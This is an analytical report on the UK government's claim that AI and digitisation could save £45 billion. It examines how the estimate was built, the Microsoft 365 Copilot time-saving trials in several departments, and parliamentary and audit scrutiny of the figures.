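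Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, broke down the £45 billion savings figure in a letter to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 10 April 2025, which Computer Weekly covered in *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. She attributed £36 billion to simplifying and automating service delivery, £6 billion to reducing fraud and error, and £4 billion to moving services to cheaper online channels. These amounts add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.

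CDDO had analysed central government, the NHS and the police, and officials scaled up its findings to the whole public sector. That assumes technology could take over a similar share of the work in councils and other bodies. Clark described the £36 billion as the conservative end of a range reaching £72 billion, which is probably why the review gave 4–7% of spending instead of a single percentage. She set no date for the gains, and said officials still had to work out with departments what the projects would cost. CDDO may have built this analysis on its 2023 work, but the estimate the auditors described from that work covered only the civil service.

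It is unclear how much of the £45 billion depends on AI. Clark estimated that AI could cut baseline spending by 31%, but a department can simplify a service without AI, for example by dropping an unnecessary form. AI could account for anything up to £36 billion, plus whatever it adds to fraud detection. Richard Pope, a consultant and former civil servant, told the committee that AI had become "synonymous with savings" when better design and ordinary digital services could also save money.

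The government was also vague about how much of the money departments could stop spending. In April 2025, DSIT told the House of Lords that it expected a "sizable proportion" of the benefits to be cashable (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). A follow-up question asked for the cashable amount, the investment needed and a breakdown by department. DSIT replied on 14 May without providing any of these and said the estimate's purpose was "to highlight the value at stake" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). When an MP asked why the 2025 Spending Review had left out the £45 billion, Darren Jones replied for the Treasury that it was a long-term estimate of potential benefits (Jones, *Public Sector*, 2025).

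Newer figures suggest that only a small part of the savings is cashable, at least in the civil service. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), guidance for officials who write business cases, gives a GDS estimate that AI could bring the civil service £6.3 billion a year. Of this, £1.1 billion would be cost reductions and £5.2 billion productivity gains, so about 17% would directly lower spending. The numbers of jobs and tasks match those in the analysis of job adverts by Ledingham and colleagues, so the estimate probably comes from that analysis. GDS has put the method on GitHub for departments to reuse.

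For the rest of the public sector, the guidance relies on earlier GDS estimates totalling £23.7 billion: £13.6 billion in health, £7.5 billion in education and £2.6 billion in the police. The estimates assume that AI and automation take over a quarter to a third of tasks in each service.

### Estimates by grade

DSIT also estimated how much of each civil service grade's work is routine, and Politico obtained the results through freedom of information requests. According to Government Transformation, the share was 62% for administrative assistants (the most junior grade), 48% for executive officers and 0% for senior civil servants. The website also lists 43% for senior executive officers and 23% for higher executive officers, but it may have swapped these two figures, because higher executive officers are the more junior and the share otherwise falls with seniority.

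Without DSIT's method, readers cannot tell whether these estimates came from CDDO's 2023 analysis or from new work. The estimates also give little indication of where jobs might go, partly because some public bodies group several grades together. Giles Wilkes of the Institute for Government warned of a "rebound effect", in which automating work creates demand for new work.

### The Copilot trials

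Three evaluations tested how much time civil servants saved with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), covered 12 organisations. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) studied its own staff in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), as did the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Both departments also took part in the GDS trial, so the three results are not fully independent.

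| | GDS | DWP | DBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| Trial period | September to December 2024 | October 2024 to March 2025 | October to December 2024 |
| Main evidence | Survey with 7,115 responses | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | One-week diaries from 32% of users |
| Comparison with non-users | None | Statistical comparison | Small interview and task groups |
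| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | 19 minutes a day | Small savings on most tasks |

GDS asked staff to estimate their average daily time saving by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It then averaged the midpoints of the bands, counting the top band as 60 minutes. More than a third of respondents reported saving over half an hour a day, and 17% noticed no clear saving.

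The respondents were probably keener on Copilot than other licence holders. Only 2% of them had not used it at all, while about a fifth of licence holders in the usage data had not used it in the previous 30 days. The government still described the 26 minutes as an average "across the full cohort of 20,000 individuals" in notes to its announcement, which Microsoft reproduced. In the 2026 guidance, the government converted the average into a year of work for 1,130 people, which again assumes that the other 12,885 licence holders saved as much time as those who answered.

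DWP had better evidence because it compared users with colleagues who had no licence. It asked both groups how long they spent on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, and adjusted for differences in grade, job, age and other characteristics. It estimated that users saved 10 to 12 minutes a day. When DWP also adjusted for interest in AI, the estimate rose to 19 minutes. It explained that AI enthusiasts may spend longer on some tasks anyway, which would hide part of Copilot's effect. That is plausible, but, as DWP acknowledged, it only asked users about their initial interest after they had tried the tool, and a good experience could have changed their answers.

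It is also unclear whether the 19 minutes is the total saved in a day. DWP defined its measure as an average across the eight tasks, and its estimates for each task, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, do average 19. These estimates add up to 155 minutes, more than a third of the working day, which is implausibly high for a daily total because only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour. The evaluation is therefore better evidence that Copilot saves time than of how much it saves.

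DBT used a stricter measure. It gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff, to make the users more typical of the department, and asked everyone with a licence to record each use of Copilot over a week. It then subtracted the time people spent on outputs they did not use, or on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. For example, a draft that takes 10 minutes instead of 30 saves 20 minutes, but if the user throws it away, DBT counts it as a loss of 10 minutes. Copilot still saved time on written work, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with it than without it.

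DBT found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. DBT interviewed only six of these colleagues, so their accounts are weak evidence that productivity stayed the same.

HM Revenue & Customs ran a trial with randomised groups and found a saving of about 12 minutes a day, according to Office Watch's *Copilot Saves "43 Minutes a Day"?*. That is close to the saving DWP found before adjusting for interest in AI.

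### Why the trials and the estimates are hard to compare

Savings of 26 and 19 minutes are about 6% and 4% of a working day of 7 hours 24 minutes. Both are far below CDDO's estimate that AI could automate almost a third of tasks, but they do not disprove it. CDDO estimated how much work any suitable AI tool might take over, whereas the trials measured how much faster people worked with one assistant while their jobs and their departments' procedures stayed the same. Copilot can help a caseworker write a letter about a benefit claim, but a system that handled the whole claim would save much more time.

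The trials also produced little evidence about the staff with the most routine work. Administrative assistants gave only 14 of the 7,115 responses to the GDS survey, and DWP gave no licences to frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres. In the GDS trial, staff from senior executive officer to Grade 6, the level just below the senior civil service, reported some of the largest savings, at more than 29 minutes a day. DSIT's estimates by grade would suggest the opposite pattern. Copilot seems to help most with writing and meetings, which DSIT may not have counted as routine.

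All three trials used the AI models of late 2024 and early 2025, and far more capable ones have appeared since. DWP warned that its findings might not apply to later versions. A new trial could well find larger time savings, but departments would still have to turn them into better services or lower spending. In DWP's survey, 89% of the users who saved time spent it on other work, which may well have been useful but did not reduce the pay bill.

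By a rough calculation, these savings fall far short of the £45 billion. The public sector spends about £260 billion a year on staff. If every public employee saved 26 minutes a day, and each minute were worth what it costs in pay, the total would be about £15 billion, less than half of the £36 billion expected from simplification and automation. Even this estimate is generous, because it leaves out the cost of the tools and assumes that everyone saves the same amount of time, although many nurses, teachers and police officers spend much of the day away from a desk.

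### The dispute over the figures

On 5 March 2026, the PAC's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, questioned the 26-minute figure in a letter to the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, Catherine Little, published as the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026). He asked how officials had calculated such a "curiously specific" figure and whether they had left out any tasks or groups of staff. He also asked how the time saved would benefit the public sector, and whether the benefits would exceed the cost of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security. He requested an integrated plan for overcoming poor data, skills shortages and legacy systems, because the government's digital roadmap was "short on detail" about how and when the gains would arrive.

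Clifton-Brown thanked Little for a letter of "23 January 2025". The year should almost certainly be 2026, because GDS did not publish the 26-minute figure until June 2025, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary of the Cabinet Office regarding AI efficiencies* (2026) is filed under an inquiry that opened in May 2025.

In its 2025 report, GDS had already answered Clifton-Brown's question about the calculation. The trials had not answered his harder questions about costs and benefits. GDS reported that 85% of users thought Copilot was good value, which is an opinion rather than a calculation, and DBT said it still needed to assess value for money. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026) replied to Clifton-Brown on 23 March, and the committee published the reply on 20 April.

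The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was harsher about the claimed £45 billion saving. *Rewiring the state*, its report published on 3 June 2026, listed "hype" as one of four barriers to digital government and gave the "supposed" saving as an example. The committee argued that such claims damage the government's credibility, demoralise civil servants and teach them that optimism matters more than honest results.

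Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, had told the committee that the method behind the £45 billion figure was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". She expected some large, easy gains at first, then many smaller projects that might each take 18 months to save 1%. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government also doubted the total in October 2025, because most government spending goes on salaries and infrastructure, according to Fudzilla's *UK's £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025).

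The government has good evidence for its narrower claim that AI can save time. Kyle argued in Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Copilot AI saves civil service hours of admin work* that the GDS trial showed AI was "a present reality", and DWP's comparison with non-users supports him. The 2026 guidance also cites a study in which customer support staff with an AI tool handled 14% more inquiries an hour, a measure of output rather than opinion. According to the same guidance, Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity, used an AI system to cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000. These results make large savings plausible in call centres, where AI can deal with a whole inquiry. GDS estimates that automating customer service tasks could save up to £1 billion a year, a small part of the £45 billion.

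The guidance should also lead to more careful forecasts. Officials must avoid counting the same benefit twice and should test their assumptions, for example by comparing a tool that cuts the time for a task by 15% with one that cuts it by 30%. But the guidance does not cover how to track benefits once a project is under way.

### What the government measures now

The January 2026 roadmap repeated the £45 billion figure, according to HTN's *Roadmap for modern digital government sets out key aims* (2026). Nine months later, HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) gave the best official figures on what departments have actually saved. Departments reported £16 billion of gains in 2025-26, equal to 4.1% of their day-to-day budgets, against a target of 2%. About £9.2 billion came from efficiencies, where departments spent less for the same results or achieved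 more for the same money. The other £7.2 billion came from spending less for other reasons, such as lower demand or cancelled plans.

The Treasury did not attribute any of these efficiencies to AI. It has no separate category for AI, and none of its examples involve AI. The closest category, technology and digital transformation, accounted for £366 million, or 4% of the efficiencies. That probably understates technology's contribution, because the Treasury counts digital redesign of services under another heading and £2.4 billion of the efficiencies had no detailed breakdown. In one example, DWP saved about £24 million by improving its online services so that fewer people needed to call.

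These figures are more useful than the earlier estimates because departments had to set a baseline and subtract the cost of achieving each efficiency. But the departments supplied the data, and the NAO did not audit it. From 2026-27, large departments will publish their results in their annual reports and accounts. Unless they report AI separately, nobody will be able to compare its contribution with the £45 billion.

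Measuring how much staff time AI saves across government will also be difficult. In November 2025, the Cabinet Office rejected a common policy for recording how civil servants spend their time, according to Beyond the Vote (2025). The Cabinet Office argued that departments should decide for themselves and already had ways of reporting their activities. Without a common record, the government has no shared baseline for checking whether routine work takes less time than before.

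The NAO returned to the subject several times in 2026. In a July report on workforce planning, it cited the £45 billion in savings that the government expected and urged departments to plan for AI's effects on staff numbers, roles and skills. It noted that 76% of civil servants expected AI to change how they do their jobs within five years.

In October, the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* described how the Ministry of Justice introduced Justice Transcribe, an AI tool that transcribes probation officers' meetings to give them more time for public protection and rehabilitation. The NAO used it as a practical example for other public bodies and treated realising and sustaining the benefits as a separate step after introducing a tool at scale.

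A week later, the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* reported "indications of positive impact" on customer service and productivity from DWP's experiments, which included AI tools to keep child maintenance payments flowing and to produce staff training materials. It also found that DWP needed to share lessons more effectively across the organisation and give staff more confidence to try new things.
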